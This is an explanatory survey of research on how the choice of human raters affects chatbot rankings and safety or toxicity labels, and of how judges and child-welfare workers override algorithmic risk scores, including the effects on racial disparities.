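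The rankings differed by region. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among US participants than it did overall, a small Llama model ranked seven places lower in Asia, and Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher in Africa. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because rankings based on only 100 people were noisy, with the top ten models nearly level. Rankings also varied with the topic. Zephyr 7B ranked high in conversations about controversial subjects but not in unguided ones, and Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern. But topics can't explain all the differences between people, because participants who asked the same question, such as whether God exists, still rated the replies differently.

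Kirk and colleagues also applied their ranking method to votes from Chatbot Arena. OpenAI's GPT models did significantly worse in PRISM than on Arena, and some open models did significantly better. These differences may be due to the raters or to the prompts, since Arena has more prompts about coding and PRISM has more about politics and religion.

They then simulated letting a panel of 100 people choose one model for everyone. Compared with mixed panels, panels of American men tended to choose models that the whole US sample liked less. Panels of white Americans chose models that the whole sample liked more but non-white participants liked less. Even the most popular model in the US had only a 45% chance of being a participant's favourite among the four on offer.

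PRISM's participants all spoke English and were disproportionately white, Western and educated, and its regional groups were small. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) report a much larger study, HUMAINE, with 23,404 participants in the UK and the US. They recruited 22 groups defined by country and by age, ethnicity or politics, and each group supplied 1,848 to 2,636 comparisons. Participants sent the same messages to two unnamed models for at least three turns, then picked a winner overall and on four qualities. The researchers reweighted the results to match the two countries' censuses.

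Gemini 2.5 Pro came first of 28 models overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In the UK, it came second in the younger group and tenth in the older one. A leaderboard with mostly young American voters could therefore have had a different winner.

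Chance also affects these figures, because many of the lower-ranked models scored almost the same. But chance is unlikely to explain why age mattered about twice as much as ethnicity, since the groups were of similar size. Participants chose their own topics, so the age gap could partly reflect older people asking about different things. Petrova and colleagues work for Prolific, which supplied the participants and has a commercial interest in showing that the choice of raters matters.

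### Judgments of safety and offence

Raters also produce the answer keys for tests of whether a chatbot is safe or a filter catches hate speech. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, collected safety ratings of conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something harmful. One set has 990 conversations and 173 raters from India and the US. The other has 350 conversations, each judged by the same 123 US raters. Removing 19 careless raters left 104 judgments of each conversation, while most projects collect three to five.

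Google's in-house safety experts also judged the 350 conversations, and they disagreed with the crowd's majority on 34% of them. In 30% of the conversations, the experts said "unsafe" and the crowd said "safe"; in 4%, it was the reverse. The chatbot's rate of unsafe conversations would therefore be 26 percentage points lower using the crowd's judgments than using the experts'. DICES covers only one chatbot, so it can't show whether the choice of raters would change a ranking of chatbots.

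*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023), a related analysis of safety ratings, found no clear effect of race or gender alone, but the combination of the two did matter. Among Asian raters, women reported fewer safety risks than men, while among white and South Asian raters, women reported more. As with the error rates in Gender Shades, looking at one trait at a time would have missed the pattern.

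Raters' attitudes can matter more than their demographics. *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) asked 641 Americans to rate 15 posts, then measured their beliefs with questionnaires. Five posts were anti-Black, five were harmless posts in African American English, and five contained swearing not aimed at anyone. The table shows correlations between raters' beliefs and their ratings, where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

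| Rater's attitude | Rates anti-Black posts as racist | Rates African American English as racist | Rates swearing as offensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds racist beliefs | −0.57 | 0.09 | Not significant |
| Thinks hate speech does harm | 0.53 | Not significant | Not significant |
| Is politically conservative | −0.44 | 0.08 (borderline) | 0.17 |
| Values tradition | −0.24 | Not significant | 0.25 |

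A correlation of −0.57 means that racist beliefs account for about a third of the variation in how racist people found the anti-Black posts. The raters' race made no significant difference to those ratings, but only 13% of the raters were Black, so the study could have missed a small effect. A panel can therefore match the census by race and still produce a skewed answer key if its members' attitudes are unusual. The links between raters' attitudes and their ratings of posts in African American English were very weak in this study. They were somewhat stronger in a second study, in which 173 people rated 571 posts and conservatives more often called such posts racist or offensive.

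Sap and colleagues then compared the second set of ratings with the scores of Perspective API, a widely used tool for detecting toxic comments. On anti-Black posts, the tool's scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of people who scored high on racist beliefs, and at 0.17 with those of people who scored low. An evaluator who used the first group's ratings as the answer key would rate the tool more highly. The difference between the two correlations narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and Sap and colleagues call this part of their work a pilot.

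### Errors that groups share

A perfectly representative panel can still be wrong if people in every group make the same mistake. Petrova and colleagues cite Hosking and colleagues, who found that human raters give too little weight to factual errors and that an assertive tone biases their ratings. They also cite a finding that people are less sensitive to errors than advanced language models are, and favour replies that agree with their own position.

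Caoui estimated what voters valued in 241,768 LMArena contests and found that they strongly disliked tentative replies. They liked bold text, tables and lists, especially when asking for information or practical advice. They also tended to prefer models that do well on standard benchmarks, so they were not judging on style alone. Caoui measured accuracy by each model's benchmark scores, not by checking individual replies. Some of the tentative replies may have been less useful, in which case voters were right to mark them down.

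In PRISM, longer replies got higher ratings even under the 50-word limit. Replies containing phrases such as "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions" got lower ratings, and refusals got even lower ones. Together, the style features that Kirk and colleagues tested explained only 6% of the variation in ratings, so content and personal taste could explain much of the rest.

Changing the mix of raters doesn't correct an error that every group makes equally often. If 60% of young people and 60% of old people prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, the wrong answer gets 60% of the vote however an evaluator weights the two groups. Checking the facts would help. If only young people were fooled, adding older people to the panel would reduce the error, though checking the facts would still be better. None of these studies establishes whether some groups are more easily swayed by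 confidence than others.

### Disagreement as noise or as information

Dataset makers have usually treated disagreement between raters as noise. They ask a few people to label each item and combine the answers into one, assuming that people misread, get tired or click at random, and that these mistakes cancel out. If each rater is right 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority of five raters will be right 84% of the time. Some disagreement certainly is noise. For example, some of the raters whom Aroyo and colleagues excluded had worked suspiciously fast or given every conversation the same label. Chiang and colleagues also report that Arena's votes agree well with those of experts, which suggests that a crowd's combined judgment can be sound.

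Majority voting lowers accuracy when most raters make the same mistake. If 60% of people believe a confidently stated falsehood, a single rater is right 40% of the time, and the majority of five raters is right only 32% of the time.

Aroyo and colleagues instead treat differences between raters as diversity that a safety test should measure. Sap and colleagues likewise consider majority votes inadequate for judging toxic language, and suggest that models should predict how ratings vary between people. They worry that a majority vote can erase the views of a consistent minority. If 90% of one group finds a reply acceptable and 80% of another finds it offensive, a panel drawn mostly from the first group will label it acceptable, however large the panel is.

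But it would be odd to give every sincere opinion equal weight. Sap and colleagues themselves count it as bias when raters with racist beliefs fail to recognise anti-Black posts as toxic. Some dataset makers give raters a detailed definition of hate speech, or even choose raters for their liberal views. This may reduce disagreement, but some of the resulting datasets still wrongly mark African American English as toxic. Aroyo and colleagues also concede that researchers need better ways to tell sincere disagreement from disagreement caused by carelessness or badly designed questions.

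Which view is right depends on what the raters are judging. If they are judging whether a chatbot gave the correct date for a battle, anyone who disagrees with the right answer is mistaken. The evaluator should look up the date or, if that is impossible, combine independent judgments. Judging whether a reply breaks a company's written rules is similar, and wide disagreement suggests that the rules are unclear or the raters careless. Expert labels make sense here, but they measure compliance with the rules, and the rules may not match what users find harmful.

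When evaluators ask raters whether they find a reply offensive, or which of two replies they prefer, each rater is the best authority on their own reaction. Differences between groups are therefore part of the result, and evaluators should report them alongside the average. A gap between groups can still be noise, so it is worth checking that it reappears in a second sample from the same groups.

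A company that can release only one model still has to decide whose preferences count. It could choose the model with the highest average rating or, as Khalaf and colleagues propose, the model that does best for its least satisfied group. The two aims can conflict, as they did in PRISM's simulation.

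## Court records of judges who overrode risk scores

Many US courts give judges a score that predicts how likely a defendant is to reoffend or miss a court date. Court records often contain the score, the judge's decision and the defendant's race, so researchers can check, across tens of thousands of cases, whether judges' decisions differ by race among defendants with the same score. Researchers can learn much less from these records about why a judge departed from the score or whether the judge was right to do so.

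### From a score to a recommendation

Almost all of these scores are weighted checklists. An official answers a set of questions about the defendant, and each answer carries a fixed number of points based on a statistical analysis of earlier cases. Kentucky's 2011 checklist had twelve questions. A new charge while another case was pending added seven points. Earlier misdemeanour convictions, a history of drug or alcohol abuse, and the lack of a verified local address added two points each, and an earlier felony conviction added one.

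Kentucky called scores of 0 to 5 low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. A judge who hears "moderate" knows that the defendant is riskier than someone labelled "low", but not how likely the defendant is to miss court.

Turning the labels into recommendations requires deciding what judges should do about each one. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, stresses that this is a policy choice, because the same predictions are compatible with many recommendations. In June 2011 Kentucky's legislature, which wanted fewer people in jail, recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. The recommendation covered 90% of cases, although judges had been granting such release in only 32%. It applied to scores below 14, whereas a cutoff of 4 would have matched what judges were already doing.

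The choice of cutoff also determines what counts as an override. Requiring $500 bail from a defendant with 8 points was normal practice in May 2011 but overrode a recommendation in July. A high override rate may therefore mean only that the legislature asked for a large change in practice.

Virginia uses a risk score at sentencing. A state commission analysed 1,500 people convicted of nonviolent crimes to predict who would be convicted of another felony within three years. It set a cut-off meant to pick out the 25% with the lowest risk. If a defendant scores below the cut-off, the box for "Recommended for Alternative Punishment" is ticked on the judge's cover sheet. Alternative punishment means probation or a shorter jail term in place of the usual sentence.

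Judges can easily override the scores in both states. A Kentucky judge had to give a reason, but a few words such as "flight risk" were enough. Virginia requires a written reason only when a sentence falls outside the state's guidelines, and the score widened the range of sentences that comply with them. A judge who ignores the tick and imposes the ordinary guideline sentence still complies, so doesn't have to give a reason.

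### Kentucky's recommendation of release without money bail

Money bail is a sum that defendants must put up to leave jail before trial. Those who can't pay stay in jail, although no court has convicted them. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes a man arrested in Fayette County, Kentucky, in 2018 who couldn't pay $7,500 and spent 83 days in jail.

Kentucky judges usually set bail by telephone within 24 hours of the defendant's arrival at the jail. A court employee describes the defendant and the alleged crime, and the judge decides within a few minutes. Judges already had access to the risk labels before June 2011, and the formula behind the labels did not change. The new law added a recommendation for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants but not for high-risk defendants. Albright could therefore measure the effect of the recommendation separately from the effect of the prediction.

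Albright studied about 131,000 bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013. Albright's first method was to compare the change in the rate of release without money bail among low-risk and moderate-risk defendants with the change among high-risk defendants over the same period. The rate rose by about 15 percentage points more among low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, where it started at 31%.

The second method compares only defendants near the cut-off, who are much alike. After the law, defendants just below 14 points were 12.7 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail than those just above. The recommendation explains only part of this gap, because judges also heard "moderate" for defendants below the line and "high" for those above it, and those above it more often had a felony conviction. Both differences existed before the law, when the gap at the same line was 6.5 percentage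 points. Subtracting that earlier gap leaves 6.2 percentage points for the recommendation, an increase of about 40% over the 16% rate of avoiding money bail among defendants with 14 points.

The law also required judges to consider the risk labels, which some had previously ignored, so the recommendation may not account for the whole change. To estimate how often judges had already used the labels, Albright looked at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. The gap there was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after it, which suggests that judges had been using the labels in about 80% of cases. Allowing for the other 20% lowers the estimated effect of the recommendation to between 4.6 and 6.2 points, or 30% to 40%.

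Albright argues that the recommendation protected judges from blame. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, the mistake is public, but a needless detention stays hidden. The recommendation allowed a judge to say that the legislature had advised the release. The data fit this explanation but don't test it directly, because they don't include what judges were thinking.

### Black and white defendants with the same score

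An earlier version of the paper, Albright (2024), also estimated the law's effect by race. Before the law, judges released low-risk and moderate-risk defendants of both races without money bail at similar rates, around 30%. The recommendation raised the rate by 17.5 points for white defendants and by 9.4 points for Black defendants. The difference of about 8 points has a margin of error of roughly 7 points either way. Among high-risk defendants, for whom there was no recommendation, Albright found no consistent racial gap before or after the law.

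Albright's slides compare the outcomes after the law with what would have happened if judges had followed every recommendation and required money from everyone else.

| Released without money bail | White defendants | Black defendants | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| If every judge had followed the recommendations | 94.8% | 91.5% | 3.3 points |
| Actual decisions after the law | 46.0% | 36.7% | 9.3 points |

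On these figures, judges overrode the lenient recommendation in about half of the cases it covered, and their overrides nearly tripled the racial gap that full compliance would have produced. But that gap would have been small mainly because the legislature set a threshold so generous that almost all defendants qualified. White defendants were 10 percentage points more likely than Black defendants to be rated low risk. If the legislature had recommended release only for low-risk defendants, full compliance would have produced a gap of about 10 points, slightly larger than the gap with the judges' overrides.

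The gap also came mostly from differences between judges, rather than from individual judges treating their own Black and white defendants differently. When Albright allowed each judge's response to the law to vary, the racial difference shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant. Judges who saw more Black defendants followed the recommendation less often for all defendants. A judge whose share of Black defendants was 10 percentage points higher responded to the law by about 4 points less.

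Suppose one judge hears 8,000 white and 400 Black defendants, and releases an extra 18% of each group after the law. A second judge hears 1,000 of each and releases an extra 6% of each. Neither judge treats the two races differently. Yet across both courts the release rate rises by 16.7 points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants. The gap between those increases is almost the same as the one Albright found.

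This makes it less likely that Kentucky judges were treating defendants in their own caseloads differently by race, but it doesn't rule out prejudice. A judge might be harsher with everyone in a county because many of the people arrested there are Black. Albright instead suggests that elected judges in racially mixed counties may have expected the recommendation to protect them less from blame. Albright also checked the judges' race, sex and experience, how contested their elections were, and local crime rates. None of these explained the pattern, but it was no longer statistically significant once the analysis included whether a county was rural. City and rural judges may have differed in ways that had little to do with race.

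The racial finding dates from 2019, when Albright presented early results as *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*. The April 2025 version keeps the main finding about recommendations, with an estimate of 30% to 40% instead of 50%, but omits the analysis by race without giving a reason. The 8-point difference therefore comes from an earlier draft. The omission does not necessarily mean that Albright has withdrawn the result, and another study supports the main pattern. According to Albright, the law professor Megan Stevenson found in 2018 that Kentucky judges with more white defendants became more lenient after the same law, and that no change in racial disparity remained once she accounted for differences between courts.

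### Virginia's sentencing score

Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied the risk score that Virginia introduced in July 2002 for people convicted of drug, theft or fraud offences. To find out whether judges used the score, they first compared defendants just below and just above the cut-off, who were almost identical except that the form recommended alternative punishment only for those below. Defendants just below the cut-off were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. This showed that judges used the score, although they gave alternative punishment to fewer than half of the people recommended for it.

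Stevenson and Doleac compared sentences before and after July 2002 for offenders who were and were not eligible for a score. The score had no detectable effect on the overall incarceration rate. Judges gave shorter sentences to people with low scores and longer ones to people with high scores, and the two changes cancelled out. They found no robust evidence that reoffending fell.

Stevenson and Doleac also found no evidence that the score changed racial disparities across the state. Black defendants had higher scores than white defendants, but judges already gave them harsher sentences before the score existed. The estimate is imprecise. In their *Online Appendix* (2023), the estimated change in Black defendants' relative sentence length ranges from a fall of about 3% to a rise of about 6%, depending on how many years they include. None of these estimates differs significantly from zero,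 but the margin of error on the highest extends to a rise of about 15%.

The statewide average also hides differences between courts. Stevenson and Doleac used the jump at the cut-off to identify the judges who responded most to the score. In those courts, the racial gap widened after 2002. Black defendants became about 4 percentage points more likely to be incarcerated than comparable white defendants and received sentences about 17% longer. Part of the increase came from Black defendants' higher scores, and the rest came from judges more often being lenient with high-scoring white defendants than with Black defendants who had the same score.

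Another abstract of the 2019 paper describes the same behaviour, reporting that judges followed recommendations for leniency more often for white defendants than for Black ones. This resembles selective adherence, but the records can't show that stereotypes caused it.

The appendix directly measures the difference at equal scores, using everyone who received a score in the two years starting in July 2002. The table converts the appendix's estimates into percentages. Each row compares people who are alike in marital status and in the traits listed in the other rows.

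| Difference in sentence length | Same score | Same score and guideline sentence | Also the same judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black defendants | 27% longer | 15% longer | 12% longer |
| Young defendants | 25% shorter | 24% shorter | 23% shorter |
| Women | 17% shorter | 11% shorter | 12% shorter |
| Unemployed defendants | No clear difference | 9% shorter | 7% shorter |

The guideline sentence depends largely on the crime and the defendant's record, so the middle column rules out much of the objection that Black defendants had committed more serious crimes. The last column compares defendants of the same judge, and most of the remaining gap is still there. In Kentucky, by contrast, most of the racial difference disappeared in a comparison of this kind. The Virginia records are therefore better evidence that individual judges sentenced Black and white defendants differently. (The percentages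 count people who avoided jail as having served two weeks, so they combine the decision to jail someone with the length of the term.)

The row for unemployed defendants shows how comparing people with equal scores can mislead. Employment is one of the items in the score. If unemployment adds points, an unemployed person can reach the same total as someone with a job despite having a shorter criminal record. A judge who considers the record but not employment will then give the unemployed person a shorter sentence. That judge is weighing the factors differently from the score, not favouring the unemployed. Race is not an item in Virginia's score, so this explanation can't apply directly to race.

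The abstract of the published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024), does not mention race. It says only that judges departed from the recommendations in systematic ways that suggest other objectives. The appendix still includes the tests by race.

### Leniency towards the young

The clearest of those other objectives is mercy towards young people. Age is one of the best predictors of reoffending, so people under 23 tend to get high scores. But courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency, because they consider young people less to blame for what they do. A judge may accept that a 19-year-old is likely to reoffend and still think prison would be unjust.

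By Stevenson and Doleac's estimates, judges' overrides spared young defendants most of the extra punishment that full compliance with Virginia's risk score would have brought. After the state introduced the score, young defendants' chance of incarceration rose by 4 percentage points and their sentences by 12%, both relative to older defendants. With full compliance, the relative increases would have been 15 percentage points and 53%.

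Many of these overrides would count as mistakes if they were judged only by how well they predicted reoffending. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that earlier research used this standard and so exaggerated how badly judges predict crime. Judges' reluctance to lock up young people also helps to explain why the score did not reduce reoffending, since the young are a large part of the group most likely to commit crimes.

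Full compliance would also have reduced incarceration among eligible defendants by between 7 and 19 points in three of the four simulations in the appendix, depending on what sentence a diverted person receives. Racial disparities might have grown slightly, because fewer Black defendants had scores low enough for diversion, but this result changed with the details of the simulation.

Overrides made the racial gap in Kentucky much larger than it would have been if judges had followed every recommendation. In Virginia, judges were harsher to Black defendants at equal scores, but following every recommendation might not have narrowed the overall gap and could have widened it. A court that treats defendants with equal scores alike can still send a larger share of one group to prison if the groups' scores differ.

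### Judges and an algorithm at the same release rate

The Kentucky and Virginia studies measure how often judges departed from a recommendation and for which defendants, but not whether a particular judge predicted better than the score. Angelova and colleagues tested this with bail decisions in a mid-Atlantic city by comparing each judge with an algorithm that releases the same share of defendants.

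The judge and the algorithm have to be compared at the same release rate, because a strict judge will almost always have fewer released defendants who get into trouble than a lenient one, even if the strict judge is bad at telling high-risk defendants from low-risk ones. Suppose a judge releases 700 of 1,000 defendants. The algorithm's list is then the 700 with the lowest risk scores. If 500 people are on both lists, the result depends on the 200 whom only the judge would release and the 200 whom only the algorithm would release. Say 57 of the judge's 200 would miss court or be arrested again, compared with 40 of the algorithm's 200. The judge's list then has 17 more failures among 700 people, so its failure rate is 2.4 percentage points higher.

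Angelova and colleagues found that judges' overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, compared with following the risk scores at the same release rate. Part of this figure is an estimate, because misconduct can be observed only among defendants who were released (the selective labels problem).

Judges varied widely around this average. About 90% of them did worse than the algorithm, and most made overrides that were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm, and seem to have had useful private information and known how to use it. A rule against overrides would have made their decisions less accurate.

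Poor accuracy alone is not evidence of prejudice. A judge who overreacts to the news will make bad predictions about everyone, and Albright cites a finding by Angelova and colleagues that judges became harsher after an unrelated local defendant was arrested for a violent crime. But Angelova and colleagues also surveyed the judges, and those who did worse than the algorithm reported giving race more importance in their decisions than those who did better. This suggests that some of the bad overrides involved race. It doesn't show that race caused them, because the two groups of judges may have differed in other ways, and we can't tell from their answers how they treated a particular defendant. Judges may also be unwilling to admit that race affects their decisions.

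Evidence from Georgia is more favourable to human discretion. In *How Should Inmates Be Released from Prison?*, Kuziemko (2013) found that the state's parole board tended to hold prisoners longer when they were more likely to reoffend. After a reform abolished early release for certain offences, affected prisoners completed fewer rehabilitation programs, broke more prison rules and reoffended more often than unaffected prisoners.

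The two results are compatible. A parole board can observe a prisoner's behaviour over months or years, whereas a bail judge may have only a few minutes with a case, so the board has more private information to use. Kuziemko also compared a board's discretion with fixed sentences, which do not adjust as a prisoner changes, while Angelova and colleagues compared judges with an algorithm designed to predict misconduct. A board could do much better than a fixed sentence and still do worse than a good algorithm.

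### Other explanations for a gap at equal scores

Virginia's risk score is a weak predictor. In a randomly chosen pair of one person who reoffended and one who did not, the person who reoffended has the higher score only about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Stevenson and Doleac's more complex model, which used many more facts, including race, reached only 59%. Two people with the same score may therefore present very different risks, and a judge may know something that distinguishes them.

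Judges in both states had facts that the scores left out. Albright listened to eight sample calls on the website of Kentucky's pretrial service, and each included a description of the alleged crime from the police report. Someone accused of threatening a neighbour with a knife could have the same score as someone accused of shoplifting. But the defendants were not on the call, so the judge could not have seen the remorse or tattoos that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi mention.

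Unrecorded facts can explain a racial gap in sentences only if they differ by race among defendants who otherwise look alike. Stevenson and Doleac tested one such explanation, that the official score understated Black defendants' risk and judges who gave them longer sentences were correcting for it. They controlled for the prediction from their own model, which used race and would have picked up any such average difference in reconvictions. Black defendants' sentences were still about 12% longer. Better prediction by judges is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap, but facts unrelated to reoffending, such as the harm done to a victim, still might.

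Someone other than the judge may have caused the override. About 90% of felony convictions in Virginia come from guilty pleas, and prosecutors and defence lawyers often agree on a sentence that the judge then approves. The score is available during those negotiations. A longer sentence for a Black defendant with a low score might reflect the prosecutor's offer, the defendant's lawyer or the judge's known preferences, but the database stores only the final sentence. Training judges to recognise their biases would do little to close a gap that began with prosecutors.

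Some judges had practical reasons for ignoring the score. According to the Equal Justice Initiative, a US legal organisation, some Virginia judges said nobody had trained them to use it, and others said their area had no diversion programs. If these programs were scarcer in places where more Black defendants lived, judges would divert Black defendants less often, even if they wanted to follow every recommendation. Comparing defendants who faced the same judge removes most of this problem, which is another reason to give the 12% difference more weight than a statewide average.

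Political caution can also lead judges to depart from a score's intended purpose. Virginia's separate score for people convicted of sex offences permits longer sentences for those with high scores but doesn't recommend shorter sentences for anyone. Defendants just above one of its cut-offs got sentences about 34% longer than those just below, yet average sentences for sex offences fell after the state introduced the score. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score protected judges from political criticism for being lenient, much as Albright proposes for Kentucky. A judge who withholds leniency when a score seems to offer little protection may be thinking about the next election or reappointment, not about the defendant's race. But if voters are quicker to punish leniency towards Black defendants, the judge's caution still exposes those defendants to the voters' prejudice.

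In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020) studied New York City judges with a method that does not depend on the risk score. They used the near-random assignment of judges to estimate the average risk of misconduct among all Black and all white defendants, including those whom judges had detained. With these estimates, they found that about two-thirds of the racial gap in release rates remained between equally risky defendants, while the rest reflected differences in risk.

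Arnold and colleagues attribute the racial gap in release decisions to both racial bias and statistical discrimination, the use of race as a clue to risk. A judge who uses race this way may have no hostility towards Black defendants but still treats two equally risky people differently because of their race. The study covers release decisions in general, so it doesn't show how much of the gap came from judges overriding recommendations.

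Records can also understate unfair treatment. Scores rely heavily on past arrests and convictions, which depend partly on where police patrol and whom prosecutors charge. Suppose a Black defendant has three extra points because police stopped people more often in his neighbourhood. A white defendant with the same total may be riskier. If a judge treated them identically, the judge's record would show no disparity at equal scores, although the Black defendant would face a stricter standard.

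The records are strong evidence that judges in Virginia gave longer sentences to Black defendants than to white defendants with the same score, and weaker evidence that judges in Kentucky used their discretion in a way that favoured white defendants. They don't show how any one judge would have decided the same case if the defendant had been of another race. Some vignette studies test this by giving judges case files that differ only in the defendant's race, but the judges' decisions in these studies don't send anyone to jail or put them at risk of losing votes.

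## Evidence from child protection, housing and hiring

Child protection workers also override risk scores, but their overrides seem to have had the opposite effect to those of Kentucky's judges. The racial gap in their decisions was smaller than their tool alone would have produced. In housing, a new score changed who received help but did not narrow the racial gap. In hiring, managers who often overrode a test made worse hires.

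### Allegheny County's hotline

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, runs a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect. The law requires an investigation of some reports, such as those of sexual abuse. For most others, staff decide whether to send an investigator. A visit can protect a child, but it is intrusive and can lead to the child's removal from home.

Since August 2016 the staff have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which scores each report from 1 to 20. Its first version contained two models. One predicted whether someone would report the child again within two years if the county did not investigate. The other predicted whether the child would enter foster care within two years if the county did investigate. Both used county records of earlier reports, crime, public benefits and mental health treatment. Staff saw the higher of the two scores or, for a family with several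 children, the highest score of any child.

A screener takes the call, looks up the family's records and recommends whether to investigate. The screener then runs the tool, and a supervisor who has both the report and the score makes the final decision. Scores of 15 or more count as high risk. A foster care score of 18 or more triggers a "mandatory" investigation, but a supervisor can cancel it by documenting a reason. Supervisors cancelled the investigation for 21% of the children with that label.

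### When the displayed score was wrong

A software fault let researchers see how staff responded to bad advice. For more than a year, some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the tool missed facts about some families and displayed the wrong scores for them. Most of the errors were small. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores for 11,802 reports and compared them with the staff's decisions.

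Staff often noticed when a score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have had a higher score and about 30% of the rest. When the correct score called for a mandatory investigation, they investigated about equally often whatever score was displayed. They were worse at noticing scores that were too high, except in the highest band. They investigated 66% of all cases labelled mandatory, and 57% of those labelled mandatory by mistake.

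They had not simply ignored the tool. After its launch, the investigation rate for cases whose correct score called for a mandatory investigation rose from 58% to 71%, while the overall rate stayed at about 45%.

The correct score is only a model's estimate, so a decision that agrees with it can still be wrong. The outcomes of the investigations are better evidence. Among investigated cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the county offered services to more than half of those with understated scores, compared with 15% of the others. The decision to offer services is also a judgment by county staff, but they made it after visiting the family.

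De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that screeners could still look up the correct records and had learned to do the job without a score. People hired after the tool arrived might catch fewer errors.

### The racial gap with and without the workers

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compared the staff's decisions with a hypothetical rule of investigating every child who scored 15 or more. The racial gap was 20 percentage points under the rule and 9 points in the actual decisions. The county then sent the researchers corrected data, and *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeated the analysis with them. The table gives the corrected figures.

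| Who decided | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers, before the tool (observed) | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Workers with the tool (observed) | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| The tool alone (simulated) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

The main result still held after the correction, but the comparison of accuracy reversed. In the first analysis the tool alone was 4.5 points more accurate than workers using it, and in the second it was 2 points less accurate. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which is better. The accuracy measure was weak anyway, because investigating a family changes the chance that a child will enter foster care or be reported again.

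The tool's simulated gap depends on the cut-off. In the corrected data, about 59% of these children would have been investigated at a cut-off of 15, whereas workers investigated about 47%, so the comparison changes the share of children investigated as well as who decides. The original study tried every cut-off from 10 to 20. The tool's gap at 15 was the second-largest, but its gap was larger than the workers' at every cut-off.

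A smaller gap doesn't prove good judgment either. If workers had followed the tool in half the cases and decided the rest at random, the 17.9-point gap would have shrunk to about 9 points. Workers also don't seem to have been especially ready to overrule the tool in favour of Black families. In the original data, they declined to investigate about 31% of the Black children and 35% of the white children whom the tool scored as high risk. Because the tool gave high scores to a larger share of Black children, overruling it at similar rates spared a larger share of them from investigation.

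But the way staff handled the faulty scores makes it unlikely that their overrides were random. Cheng and colleagues observed and interviewed 13 staff members and heard plausible reasons for overriding the scores. In one case, the score was 20, partly because the family had used public mental health services more than 50 times, but the caseworker saw no point in investigating because the child was already in custody. In another, the score was only 11, but a caseworker recommended investigating because the report combined alleged drug use, young children, earlier truancy and serious dental problems.

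Many of the staff thought the tool overstated the risk for families who depend on public services, because county records don't include therapy that a family pays for privately. Black families appear in those records more often, so a worker who corrected for the overstated risk would narrow the racial gap without considering race. Five caseworkers said they did consider race, to allow for biased reporting. These conversations took place in 2021, about three years after the decisions in the data, when staff were using a newer version of the tool, so they can't establish why the earlier gap was smaller.

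The first two rows of the table cover a different question, whether the tool changed the workers' own racial gap. The gap hardly changed, but other things may have changed at the same time. In *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2023) used comparison groups to separate the tool's effect from other changes. They found that the tool reduced racial disparities in investigations, case openings and removals from home. Vaithianathan helped develop the tool.

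### A randomised trial in Colorado

The strongest evidence comes from *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026), a randomised trial of a similar tool in a large Colorado county. Teams of about five social workers there meet each weekday morning to discuss new reports. They read out the allegation, look up the family's history and talk until they agree on whether to investigate. They investigate about 30% of cases.

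The tool's score, again from 1 to 20, reflects the chance that a child will enter foster care within two years. That chance is below 0.5% at a score of 1, 14% at 15 and 48% at 20. The model uses the family's past records but not the child's race or the current allegation. Managers encouraged the teams to consult the score but did not require it, and used examples to train them not to decide on the score alone.

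The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children. It randomly assigned each household to a group whose scores teams could see or a group whose scores they could not, and the household stayed in that group if it was reported again. Teams wrote down the score in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it.

Grimon and Mills measured harm with statewide hospital records, because a child protection agency's own records depend on whom it investigates. Admissions involving an injury fell by 21%, from about 0.17 to 0.13 per child, but this narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.068). An index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which just met the threshold (*p* = 0.046). For scale, children who entered foster care scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on the index than other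 children. The share of children in the worst 1% of the index fell from 1.5% to 0.6%. This result was statistically stronger, but Grimon and Mills had not planned to test it. They found no clear change in repeat reports or removals from home.

Teams with the score seem to have become better at choosing among children with similar scores. They did not investigate more families overall, or more of the families with high scores. Investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited, compared with 6% in the control group. The teams also mentioned siblings, custody and recent changes in the family more often in their notes. Nearly all the benefit came in difficult cases, such as those with uncertainty in the notes.

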